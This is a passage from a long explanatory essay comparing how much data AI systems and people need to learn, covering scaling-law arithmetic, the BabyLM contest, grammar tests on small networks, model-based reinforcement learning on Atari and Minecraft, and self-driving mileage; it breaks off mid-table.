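Patel's calculation starts from a model of the optimal size for its training compute, but many models are much smaller. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the model, and every extra parameter makes each answer more expensive. Companies therefore often build overtrained models, which are smaller and learn from more data than the rule recommends. According to Kim and colleagues, developers now train models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

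A model ten times smaller than the best size, trained on ten times the data, uses the same compute and has about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Its size term is $10^{\alpha}$ times as large as before and its data term $10^{\beta}$ times smaller. Repeating the derivation gives

$$\frac{D}{D'} = 10\left(10^{\alpha}\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + 10^{-\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows how many times less data a larger model would need for the same loss.

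| Change | 2022 constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| From the best size to 20 times that size | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| From the best size to unlimited size | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| From the overtrained model to unlimited size | About 200 | About 160 |

So a larger model could reduce the data needed by far more than Patel's factor of ten if the starting model is badly overtrained. In that case, part of the headline gap comes from a commercial decision to keep models cheap to run, and is weak evidence about how well neural networks can learn. But even a 200-fold reduction would leave a 500-fold gap out of the original 100,000. Under the corrected constants, closing the whole gap would require a starting model more than 300 times smaller than the best size. If trained on 20 trillion tokens, that model would have only about nine million parameters, whereas frontier models have trillions.

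Meta's Llama 3 70B, at roughly 210 tokens per parameter, is a more typical case. The corrected formula puts its saving from unlimited size at about 30 times. The newest models are harder to place because most are probably mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* uses the openly released Kimi-K3 as a guide to their size. It has just under three trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time. If such a model learned from 25 trillion tokens, it would have about eight tokens for each parameter but 500 for each active one. The saving would be about five times by the first count and about 55 by the second. Neither count is clearly right, because the formula comes from models that use all their parameters.

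### Where the formula fits worst

A brain-sized network trained only on the words a person encounters would be far outside the range DeepMind measured. It would be 6,000 times as large as the largest model in DeepMind's fit and would have about 370,000 parameters per token, compared with 0.05 under the Chinchilla rule.

The formula already fits some existing models badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter for this reason. Some large models in that group had losses up to 70 percent higher than others trained with similar compute. So large models trained on little data seem to do worse than the formula predicts, although bad training settings might be the cause.

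Several newer scaling laws address this weakness. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for size and data, so it predicts that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that this prediction is wrong, especially for models that are very large or very small for their data. Their law raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power $k$ before adding $E$. With $k = 1$, it is the same as the Chinchilla law.

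The power $k$ cancels out of the derivation above, so the saving from unlimited parameters has the same form as before, with new exponents. On the two main sets of training runs that Videau and colleagues used, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by factors of about 8 and 3, compared with 14 and 8 under the Chinchilla law fitted to the same runs. The more accurate law therefore suggests that increasing model size saves less data. It is also less certain which frontier models are overtrained, because the two laws can give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ a hundredfold at frontier scale.

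These results don't cover training that repeats data, because both laws treat every token as new. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens, choosing the best number of repetitions and the best penalty on large weights for each. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, about 280 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends for 100 million tokens. According to the law they fitted, a model of unlimited size could match this model's performance at 100 million tokens with about 90 million, so increasing the size further would reduce the data needed by only about 10%.

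Kim and colleagues reached a similar result with 200 million tokens. They estimated that, with their stronger penalty on large weights, a single model of unlimited size would need 2.29 times less data than the best model trained the usual way. A model with 1.4 billion parameters already needed 2.09 times less. But averaging several smaller models worked better than their estimate for the unlimited model. A scaling law describes how much increasing model size helps under one training method, and the limit can change with the method.

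### Whether a synapse is worth a parameter

The comparison between brain and model depends on counting each synapse as one parameter, but a synapse could be worth more or less than that. Knoche cites a 2021 experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and a good imitation took five to eight layers. If all that complexity matters, a synapse could be worth many parameters.

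The neuron's complexity may not matter, though. Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor, which engineers describe with a 22-parameter model even though it only switches on and off in a computer. The 2021 experiment did not test the reverse, how many real neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. If Byrnes is right that an adult brain stores at most 100 gigabytes, 50 billion 16-bit parameters could hold all of it, which is a hundredth of the five trillion that Patel assumes for a frontier model.

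If the scaling laws are roughly right, this uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion. The savings of 7 or 160 times are already for an unlimited number of parameters, so counting each synapse as 1,000 parameters can't increase them. The number of parameters a synapse is worth matters only if very large networks follow a different law.

Byrnes doesn't believe that the brain is an enormous language model that learns quickly because of its size, though he concedes that the idea "hangs together." He rejects it partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like a Transformer's layers and because people keep learning throughout life.

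The essayist Gwern (2024) points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that intelligent animals with large brains, such as elephants and whales, tend to have long childhoods. If a larger network needs less experience, one would expect these animals to grow up faster. Their young may have more to learn, but size alone evidently doesn't make learning quick.

### People are poor at predicting text

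All these calculations hold the loss constant, and loss may be the wrong thing to compare. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 270 million tokens, roughly what a person encounters by 18, can't get its loss below about 3.5, however large it is. A model with only 75 million parameters would reach the same loss after training on 1.9 billion tokens, but it would be nowhere near as capable as an 18-year-old. Both loss estimates are extrapolations, since DeepMind's smallest dataset had five billion tokens.

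Patel would take this as proof that people follow a much better curve, but people don't reach a low loss either. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to be better than people at guessing the next token. The formula measures that skill, which isn't what people learn so efficiently. A person can run a shop or follow a proof without being able to guess the exact wording of a web page.

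This weakens the arguments both for and against larger models closing the gap. A larger model might cut the data needed to reach a given loss by only a factor of seven, yet improve at reasoning more than its loss suggests. Or it might get better at predicting text without becoming any more like a person. A scaling law for reasoning or for learning new skills would be more relevant, but it would need a good test of those abilities. Gwern expects designing one to be among the hardest parts of studying the question.

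### Gwern's proposal for a brain-sized network

Gwern thinks that very large networks could learn as people do if developers trained them differently. The idea builds on a phenomenon called grokking. In the original experiment, researchers trained a small network on an arithmetic problem. It soon memorised every training example but failed on new ones. The researchers kept training it, and much later it began to get the new ones right too.

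The usual explanation is that memorising takes large, precisely set weights. A penalty on large weights slowly makes that solution harder to maintain, until the network moves to a simpler one, such as a procedure that does the arithmetic. Gwern suspects that today's language models mostly stay at the memorising stage, because they have so much text that they can keep improving by memorising more of it and picking up shortcuts. People forget nearly everything they read, which he argues pushes the brain towards general rules.

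His recipe is almost the opposite of current practice:

- A network with more than ten trillion parameters, and possibly 100 trillion, all of them in use for every token.
- About 100 million words of text, chosen to be as varied as possible and with repetition filtered out.
- A learning rate, meaning the size of each adjustment to the weights, that repeatedly rises very high and falls again. The high phases are meant to throw the network out of solutions based on memorising, which is the "catapulting" of the title.

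Gwern argues that the network has to be huge so that training can find a smooth path from a memorised solution to a general one. The network would look like a failure until late in training, and he thinks this may be why nobody has found the effect. He still rates the hypothesis "unlikely".

Computation is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because there is so little text. One pass through 130 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes

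$$6 \times 10^{14} \times 1.3 \times 10^{8} \approx 8 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations,}$$

about a 250th of what GPT-4's training used. But the weights alone would take up 200 terabytes, and grokking can take a very large number of passes. Goedecke quotes an estimate of $3 billion to $10 billion for the project, which came from an AI model and not from any detailed plan. He doubts that a company would keep paying for months while the results showed no progress.

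Gwern's essay describes cheaper tests but reports no results from them. In one, researchers would look for a training recipe that makes models improve faster with size on the hardest 0.1 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. They would then look inside the network to see whether it had learned a real method of calculation. In another, they would train a small image classifier with the same kind of learning rate and check whether it resisted the tiny image changes that fool ordinary networks.

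The existing evidence counts somewhat against Gwern. The models that Xu, Kim and their colleagues trained were very large for their data and had strong penalties on large weights, which are two parts of the recipe. They improved smoothly, with no sudden leap, though they were tiny compared with a brain and Kim's group used an ordinary learning rate. Goedecke mentions that a nine-billion-parameter model trained on limited data showed no big jump either, and that an annual contest in training on child-sized amounts of text hasn't produced one in four years. He expects Gwern to answer that these models were too small and perhaps weren't trained for long enough. That answer could explain away almost any failure short of a full-scale attempt, but not a failure on the small tests that Gwern himself proposed.

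Even if larger models closed the gap, the first AGI might still have learned from more text than a person does. Gwern suggests that developers could shrink the finished network to make it cheap to run and then train it on as much data as they liked, since it would still benefit from knowing more.

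## Learning language from a child's quantity of words

Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how well a model trained on as many words as a child encounters would predict the next token, but not how much language it would know. They can measure that by training such a model. This is the cleanest test of pretraining efficiency because the model and the child get the same number of words, so any difference in how much language they know must come from something else.

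### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is an annual contest that began in 2023. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares these amounts with what a child hears up to age 13. The organisers supply a 100-million-word collection, which includes 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. Teams can also put together their own.

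The 2025 round, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), was the first to limit models to ten passes through the text. In 2024 more passes had brought better scores, which favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers also thought it implausible that a child goes over the same experience dozens of times.

Several of the tests use pairs of sentences. In BLiMP, one sentence of each pair is ungrammatical, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. EWoK does the same with plausible and implausible statements about the everyday world. For GLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, teams fine-tune the model on up to 10,000 examples per task. The table gives average scores on the language tests.

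| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained by the organisers | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million. At this scale, a better training method more than made up for having a tenth of the data, though the organisers call their GPT-2 run naive, and careful tuning might have narrowed the difference. GPT-BERT learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Both 2025 winners in the table also learn by filling in hidden words, and the winner trained on 10 million words focuses on the words it predicts least well. Hiding different words on each pass gives the model a new task from the same sentence, which is probably why these methods suit small amounts of text. Even so, no new entry trained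 on 100 million words beat the previous year's winner.

Other ideas borrowed from childhood have done less well. Curriculum learning, which usually means ordering the text from easy to hard, was again the most popular approach, but the best results came from changing the training task or the network's design. Only one team entered a model that learned from images as well as text. It scored 49.0 on the language tests, while the better of the organisers' two such models scored 55.8. A new track let models learn from a larger model's feedback. The winning model wrote stories that the larger model graded. It scored 54.4, barely above the organisers' own attempt at 54.1 and well below GPT-BERT.

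BabyLM has merged images and feedback into the main tracks for its fourth round, in 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also announces a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Grammar comes more easily than knowledge

Some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the previous round had also learned a wide range of grammatical constructions, including hard ones.

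The results for knowledge and reasoning are much weaker. All the models fell short of people on GLUE, and their EWoK scores stayed below 60 percent, where random guessing would score 50 percent. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) cautions that EWoK scores appear noisier than BLiMP scores, so small differences between models mean little. A paper at the 2025 BabyLM workshop tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, such as the rule to be relevant. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

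*Baby Scale* found the same pattern with much less text. It used transcripts from cameras worn by children aged six months to three years in 20 English-speaking families. A GPT-2 model trained on one family's transcripts, which averaged 142,000 tokens, chose the grammatical sentence 55 percent of the time. A model trained on all 2.8 million tokens did so 67 percent of the time. The score for everyday knowledge stayed at 50 percent regardless of the amount of training text. That result is unsurprising, since even the combined transcripts contain far fewer words than one child hears in three years.

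One likely reason for the difference is that every sentence gives some practice in grammar, while any particular fact may come up once or never. People also rarely mention what everyone present can see. When the researchers trained models on conversations that GPT-4 had invented to cover many different situations, knowledge scores rose faster as the amount of text increased. So the content of the text matters as well as the number of words.

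Small training sets also seem to prevent learning within a session. The BabyLM organisers wanted to replace GLUE's fine-tuning with instructions and examples in the prompt, but the models couldn't learn from them reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the circuits needed for this kind of learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At Patel's rate of 11.7 million words a year, a person would need more than 160 years to take in even the lower amount. With present designs, models seem to need pretraining on more text than anyone could read or hear in a lifetime before they can learn efficiently within a session.

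### Rules that children hardly ever hear

Small models do best at grammar, but some rules are still difficult for them. For example, a child might think that English forms questions by moving the first "is" in a sentence to the front. That works for "The dog is hungry," but it turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" instead of "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Children hear very few sentences that rule out the wrong theory, yet they settle on the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded in 1965 that people must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

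Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on neural networks in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They chose four rules:

- **Question formation:** the rule in the example about the dog.
- **Islands:** some parts of a sentence don't allow questions about what is inside them. "She slept after calling Tom" can't become "Who did she sleep after calling?"
- **Binding:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "himself" would be wrong.
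- **Wanna:** "Who do you want to win the race?" can't be shortened with "wanna", although "What do you wanna eat?" is fine.

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, which covers most estimates of what a child hears by age five, and on 100 million, to represent early adolescence. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech. For one version of these sets, they deleted every sentence that directly showed the right rule for any of the four phenomena. Such sentences had made up only about 0.2 percent of the total for question formation and 0.07 percent for binding.

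The test had nine types of sentence pair, with 500 pairs of each. The table shows how often the networks preferred the grammatical sentence, next to results from earlier studies of children. The networks in the columns for 10 and 50 million words saw no direct examples.

| Rule | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Original GPT-2 | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% | 80% at about five |
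| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% | 78% at four for one type, 93% at four to five for another |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% | 89% at six |
| Wanna | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% | Like adults by almost four |

Yang and colleagues conclude that 10 million words are enough to learn something about all four rules without direct examples, but the evidence is better for some rules than for others. They also tested a simple statistical model that uses only the previous four words. After 10 million words it scored 61 percent on question formation, which was better than the network, and 77 percent on "wanna", which was about the same. The network could therefore have reached its scores on these two rules from common word combinations, without learning the rules. On binding, the simple model never did better than guessing, so the network must have learned something about sentence structure to score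 73 percent.

Binding also shows the clearest gap between networks and children. Children improve from 58 percent soon after their fourth birthday to 89 percent at six. An older type of network trained on 100 million words reached only 76 percent, slightly better than the GPT-2 design trained on the same amount. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, or some seven billion words, reached 78 percent. If a six-year-old has heard about 60 million words, GPT-2 had over 100 times as many and still did worse. This ratio is very rough. The children acted out sentences or answered questions, while the networks compared probabilities, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly.

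A shortage of direct examples doesn't seem to explain why the networks stall. Among networks trained on 50 million words, those that had seen such examples scored 62 percent on binding, slightly less than those that hadn't. Neural networks can learn the rule, since OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on all nine types of pair. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary speech may contain clues that today's small networks can't use, or that children may have something besides the kind of statistical learning these networks do.

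They also tried giving networks trained on 10 million words a head start. They trained one on strings of nested brackets before English, guided another with diagrams of sentence structure, and made a third focus at first on nearby words, as a young child with a short memory might. The diagrams and the focus on nearby words improved scores on general grammar tests. None of the three methods consistently helped with the four rules, though the diagrams helped with binding and question formation. If children do have useful built-in assumptions about language, these simple methods don't capture them.

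News reports in August 2026 that babies still learn language better than AI were based on interviews in *MIT Technology Review*, not on a new experiment (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). One interviewee was Michael Frank of Stanford University, who also worked on *Baby Scale*. He said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be "a nonsense generator". That may be a fair description of its writing, but a model can learn a good deal of grammar before it can write anything sensible. Yang and colleagues trained the GPT-2 design on 30 million words, and it chose correctly in 72 percent of the island pairs without direct examples.

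### Richer input or a better learner

Children might learn language better than AI because they receive more than words, or because they learn more from the same words. Caroline Rowland, a psychologist who studies child language, favours the first explanation. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, she argues that children learn quickly because they explore, point at what interests them and talk with other people.

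The poor results for images and feedback in BabyLM are only weak evidence against this view. Half of the 100 million words in the organisers' image collection are photo captions, and looking at captioned photographs is not much like watching a parent pour milk while talking about it. A language model that grades stories is also a poor substitute for a parent who wants to know what the child means.

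Children born blind provide better evidence. They learn language too, so sight can't be essential for grammar, though touch, movement and conversation might be.

The best way to separate the two explanations is to give a model one child's experience and then change either the input or the learning method. Researchers at Princeton University recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days (*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, 2026). Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues then trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight of these children, between 6 and 27 million words per child (*The Richness of Experience*, 2026).

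Each model started with random weights and received the speech in the order the child had heard it. One part of the model learned to divide the sound into 20-millisecond units. Another learned to predict the next unit, and the model stored as words the sequences it could predict reliably. Each simulated day ended with a replay of selected earlier speech, mostly from recent days, imitating how the brain seems to replay memories during sleep.

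Without this replay, the first model had learned no words by the child's second birthday, Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a Russian news report on the study. With replay, the models learned about 37 English speech sounds in roughly 15 months and went on to recognise thousands of words. Models that heard only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, as Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reports in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

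The experiment shows that changing the learning method can turn failure into success on the same recordings. If replay counts as extra data, as Byrnes argues, some of the improvement came from more practice. The models also had an easier task than the children, because the researchers had transcribed the recordings and converted them back into clean synthetic speech. Each model's vocabulary grew at much the same pace as the child's, but partly because of tuning. With identical settings, all the models learned at nearly the same speed, while the children differed by as much as ten months in the age at which they knew half the words on a standard checklist.

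The Princeton models learned to recognise words only as sounds, not what they meant. Learning meanings probably does require richer input. In 2024, researchers at New York University used video and speech from one baby's head camera to train a model that matched words such as "ball" and "crib" to pictures. *How do babies learn words?* in Science News reports that the model confused "hand" with "sand" because most of its pictures of hands came from the beach. A child who has used their hands to eat and to play indoors is unlikely to make that mistake.

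The evidence so far suggests that the gap in grammar comes mostly from how children learn, and that much of the gap in word meanings and everyday knowledge comes from what they see and do. The Princeton team plans to add images and interaction with an environment to its models. If the models then learned grammar from fewer words, there would be a much stronger case that richer input helps explain the grammar gap too.

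## Learning games and physical skills from little practice

Someone learning a game or a physical skill has to act and see what happens, and machines have often needed far more of this practice than people. The usual example is DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people, which Knoche converts to about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days on 12 training set-ups. Each set-up produced about 25,000 new steps a second, and an average step covered 0.369 seconds of game time:

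$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times (44 \times 86{,}400) \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 13{,}300\ \text{years}$$

Bouchard's figure of 60,000 years is more than four times as high, so the total is uncertain, but either figure far exceeds the time people spend practicing. Knoche says a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year of play, though that is a lower standard than the top league, which AlphaStar reached.

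AlphaStar learned without a world model. Training adjusted its policy, the part that chooses actions, using the results of games it had played, so more learning required more games. Model-based reinforcement learning needs much less real play because the agent can do most of its practice in a simulator it has learned itself.

### How a learned simulator saves practice

A model-based agent goes through four steps again and again:

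1. It plays for a while and records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed.
2. A neural network trains on this record to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, written $p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$. This network is the world model.
3. The agent practises or searches inside the world model. Each predicted state serves as the starting point for the next prediction, so an imagined game can run for many steps while the real one stands still.
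4. The training program adjusts the policy to favour the actions that worked best in imagination. The agent then returns to the real game, where the improved policy reaches new situations for the world model to learn from.

The agent then needs real play only to build and correct the world model, as *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains. In each round, an early system, SimPLe, used 6,400 real frames to train the world model and then 16,000 imagined runs to train the policy, according to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026).

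The Dreamer systems practise in step 3. The policy plays imagined games, and training strengthens the choices that lead to high predicted rewards. The EfficientZero systems search instead. Before each move, they try out several sequences of actions in the world model and estimate the value of each:

$$\hat{V} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_t + \gamma^H\, \hat{V}(\hat{s}_H)$$

The sum covers the predicted rewards over $H$ imagined steps, and $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the network's estimate of what the final state is worth. Training then teaches the policy to choose the best move directly. EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) also repeats the search on old recorded situations with its newest world model, so it can learn from the same moment more than once.

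Errors in the world model limit how far ahead an agent can usefully imagine. If each predicted step had a 95 percent chance of being right, all the steps in a 15-step run would be right only 46 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the 15 steps used by DreamerV3 (2023) may be too many. Early in training, when its world model is still poor, EfficientZero V2 relies more on rewards it actually received.

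### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little play is Atari 100k. An agent starts untrained on each of 26 Atari games and gets 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. The human players used for comparison had a similar amount of time to get to know each game, according to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026). Researchers convert the scores to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

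A score of 1 matches the person. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across the 26 games. With the same amount of play, SimPLe had a mean of 0.44 and a median of 0.14, so sample efficiency improved a lot in about five years.

A few very large wins raise the mean, though, and EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. The table shows some of its best and worst results.

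| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Knoche notes that most of the easy wins come in games that require quick reactions and give points often. The losses are mainly in games where rewards come late or rarely, such as Private Eye and Seaquest, and in games with large mazes to explore, such as Ms. Pac-Man. On nine of the 26 games, the person beat every deep learning agent that Wang and colleagues listed.

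A world model helps little when rewards are rare, because it can't learn to predict a reward the agent has never received. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. A person guesses the aim at once, but a player pressing buttons at random scores nothing. This fits the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which people became much slower once a game's familiar cues were removed. EfficientZero V2 never scored in Freeway, but it was probably unlucky, since several weaker agents scored above 20.

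The choice of games also favours machines. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, point out that none of the 26 games requires advanced exploration or memory. They average the middle half of their results, so a few huge scores can't distort the figure. Their agent, which has no world model to practise in, scored 0.96 on this measure, just short of the human level.

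They also tested the effect of size. The agent they started with had 39 million parameters and scored 0.84. A version about five times as large scored 0.72, probably because it fitted its small amount of data too closely. Training five networks of the original size and averaging their estimates raised the score to 0.96, but used about eight times as much computing power. Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit from averaging in language models. So a larger network doesn't automatically learn more from the same experience, even if a larger brain does.

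Atari 100k is the closest to a test of pretraining efficiency, since each network starts with random weights, but it measures skill at one game rather than general ability. The human player brings a lifetime of other experience, which makes the machine's 15 wins more impressive. But the two hours exclude the machine's imagined and repeated practice, which Byrnes would count. *Mixture-of-World Models* trains a single model on all 26 games, which removes the single-game limitation, and the model's overall score is 110 percent of the human level.

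### Minecraft without playing

Minecraft is a harder test because its worlds are vast and getting a diamond requires making a long series of tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes how DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from scratch, without human examples. Every copy found one within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at the game's 20 steps a second.

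Dreamer 4 learned without playing the actual game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players' screens, key presses and mouse movements. A network first learned to predict the video that would follow each action. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, the policy practised inside the learned simulator, starting from situations in the recordings.

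The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new worlds, with 60 minutes in each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 percent. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which had imitated about 100 times as much video, rarely got beyond making sticks. Part of Dreamer 4's advantage came from its practice in imagination, which helped most with the hardest items.

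Still, Dreamer 4 is far less sample efficient than humans. The recordings amount to about five months of someone's waking life, and experienced players find a diamond in 20 minutes on average. The researchers also prompted Dreamer 4 with the right sequence of tasks, so it didn't have to work out the order itself.

More promisingly for sample efficiency, the simulator needed the players' actions for only some of the recordings. When Hafner and colleagues used all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it, the simulator retained at least 85 percent of the improvement in prediction that came from having all the actions. In a separate test, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world. The simulator still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two other regions, which look very different and for which it had only video. It had apparently learned how things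 behave mostly from video, and needed relatively few examples with actions to connect this to the controls.

### Starting with objects and goals

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, EMPA, that started with the concept of an object instead of learning it with a neural network. It also started with the assumptions that a game contains types of object, that things happen when objects touch, and that some events win or lose the game. EMPA represented each possible set of rules as a short program and used Bayesian inference to work out which programs best explained what it had seen.

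These assumptions make the problem much smaller. With ten types of object there are at least $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. EMPA also chose its experiments well. If it had never seen a key touch a door, it would plan a route to make that happen, even with no reward in sight.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, using a measure that rewards both progress and speed:

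$$\text{learning efficiency} = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games. A standard deep learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The deep learning agent needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and hadn't solved the rest after a million.

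When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned experiments with mostly random exploration, it failed badly on games that required a long sequence of actions before any reward. A good prior about rules was therefore not enough, and EMPA also needed a good way of choosing what to try.

EMPA had two large advantages over a person. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to identify them from an image. It also described possible rules in the same programming language as the games, so its hypotheses always included the true rules. The experiment shows that a good prior can reduce the practice needed, perhaps a thousandfold on these games, but the researchers supplied that prior by hand.

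### Getting the prior from elsewhere

Later systems were designed to work without some of this help. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that works from images. It assumes that a scene consists of objects that mostly move along simple paths and occasionally affect each other, and it learns the details as it plays. It mastered various games within 10,000 steps, a tenth of the Atari 100k allowance, but its designers had made the games for this purpose, using plain coloured shapes.

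A language model can supply much more general knowledge. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, an agent in which a language model writes the rules of the game and useful high-level actions that people had to write for earlier systems. After learning an action for moving to a place in one maze game, the agent reused it in two others. It solved some complex tasks that competing agents failed. But Ahmed and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the number of tokens the language model processes, so their figures don't show how much less play the agent needed.

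PlaySmith, the system presented in *From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to learning a game from scratch. For each of eight simple browser games, it gets six recorded episodes of at most 400 decisions each. A model that handles both images and text identifies the objects. PlaySmith then compares how each object moved after different key presses to separate what the player controls from what moves by itself. The model uses this evidence to write one program that predicts the game and a second that uses those predictions to choose moves.

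PlaySmith averaged 0.71 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a program with access to the game's internal state. It beat the reference program on two games and scored 0 on another. With a cheaper DeepSeek model, it averaged 0.30, compared with 0.10 when the same model chose every move directly from screenshots. These results show that a usable world model can come from very little play, but Tong and colleagues didn't test people, so they don't show how PlaySmith compares with a human beginner.

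*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, using 12 games from the same family as EMPA's. It tested 32 people and eight language models that reason in text before acting. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the study measures how efficiently they learn within a session, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

| Learner | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the best language model | 65% |
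| EMPA | 64% |
| Standard deep learning agent | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest language model | 11% |

The best language models also needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while EfficientZero V2 and the standard deep learning agent needed orders of magnitude more. To win the same level again, people took a median of 32 steps and the language models 45 to 88, partly because the smaller language models often repeated their first winning route even when they had described a shorter one. The language models had some help, since they received the objects' positions as text and general hints about such games.

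Pretraining can therefore work about as well on these games as the hand-written assumptions about objects and goals that give EMPA its advantage over ordinary deep learning agents. However, that pretraining takes trillions of tokens.

### Learning to drive

Outside language, driving is the most popular comparison between human and machine learning. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, and Byrnes uses 30. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 to 900 miles.

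In August, Waymo put its total at more than 200 million miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). By late October it had passed 300 million, according to Sundar Pichai, who runs Waymo's parent company, Alphabet (quoted in 观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). The August total must already have been well above 200 million, because Waymo was adding 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million miles, though Kothari notes that this may include trips with a human supervisor (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla's customers have driven about ten billion miles with its system steering and a person watching.

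The last column of the table compares each total with the 93,000 hours a sixteen-year-old has been awake, also at 30 miles an hour.

| Fleet | Miles | Compared with 600 to 900 miles of practice | Compared with a waking life to age 16 |
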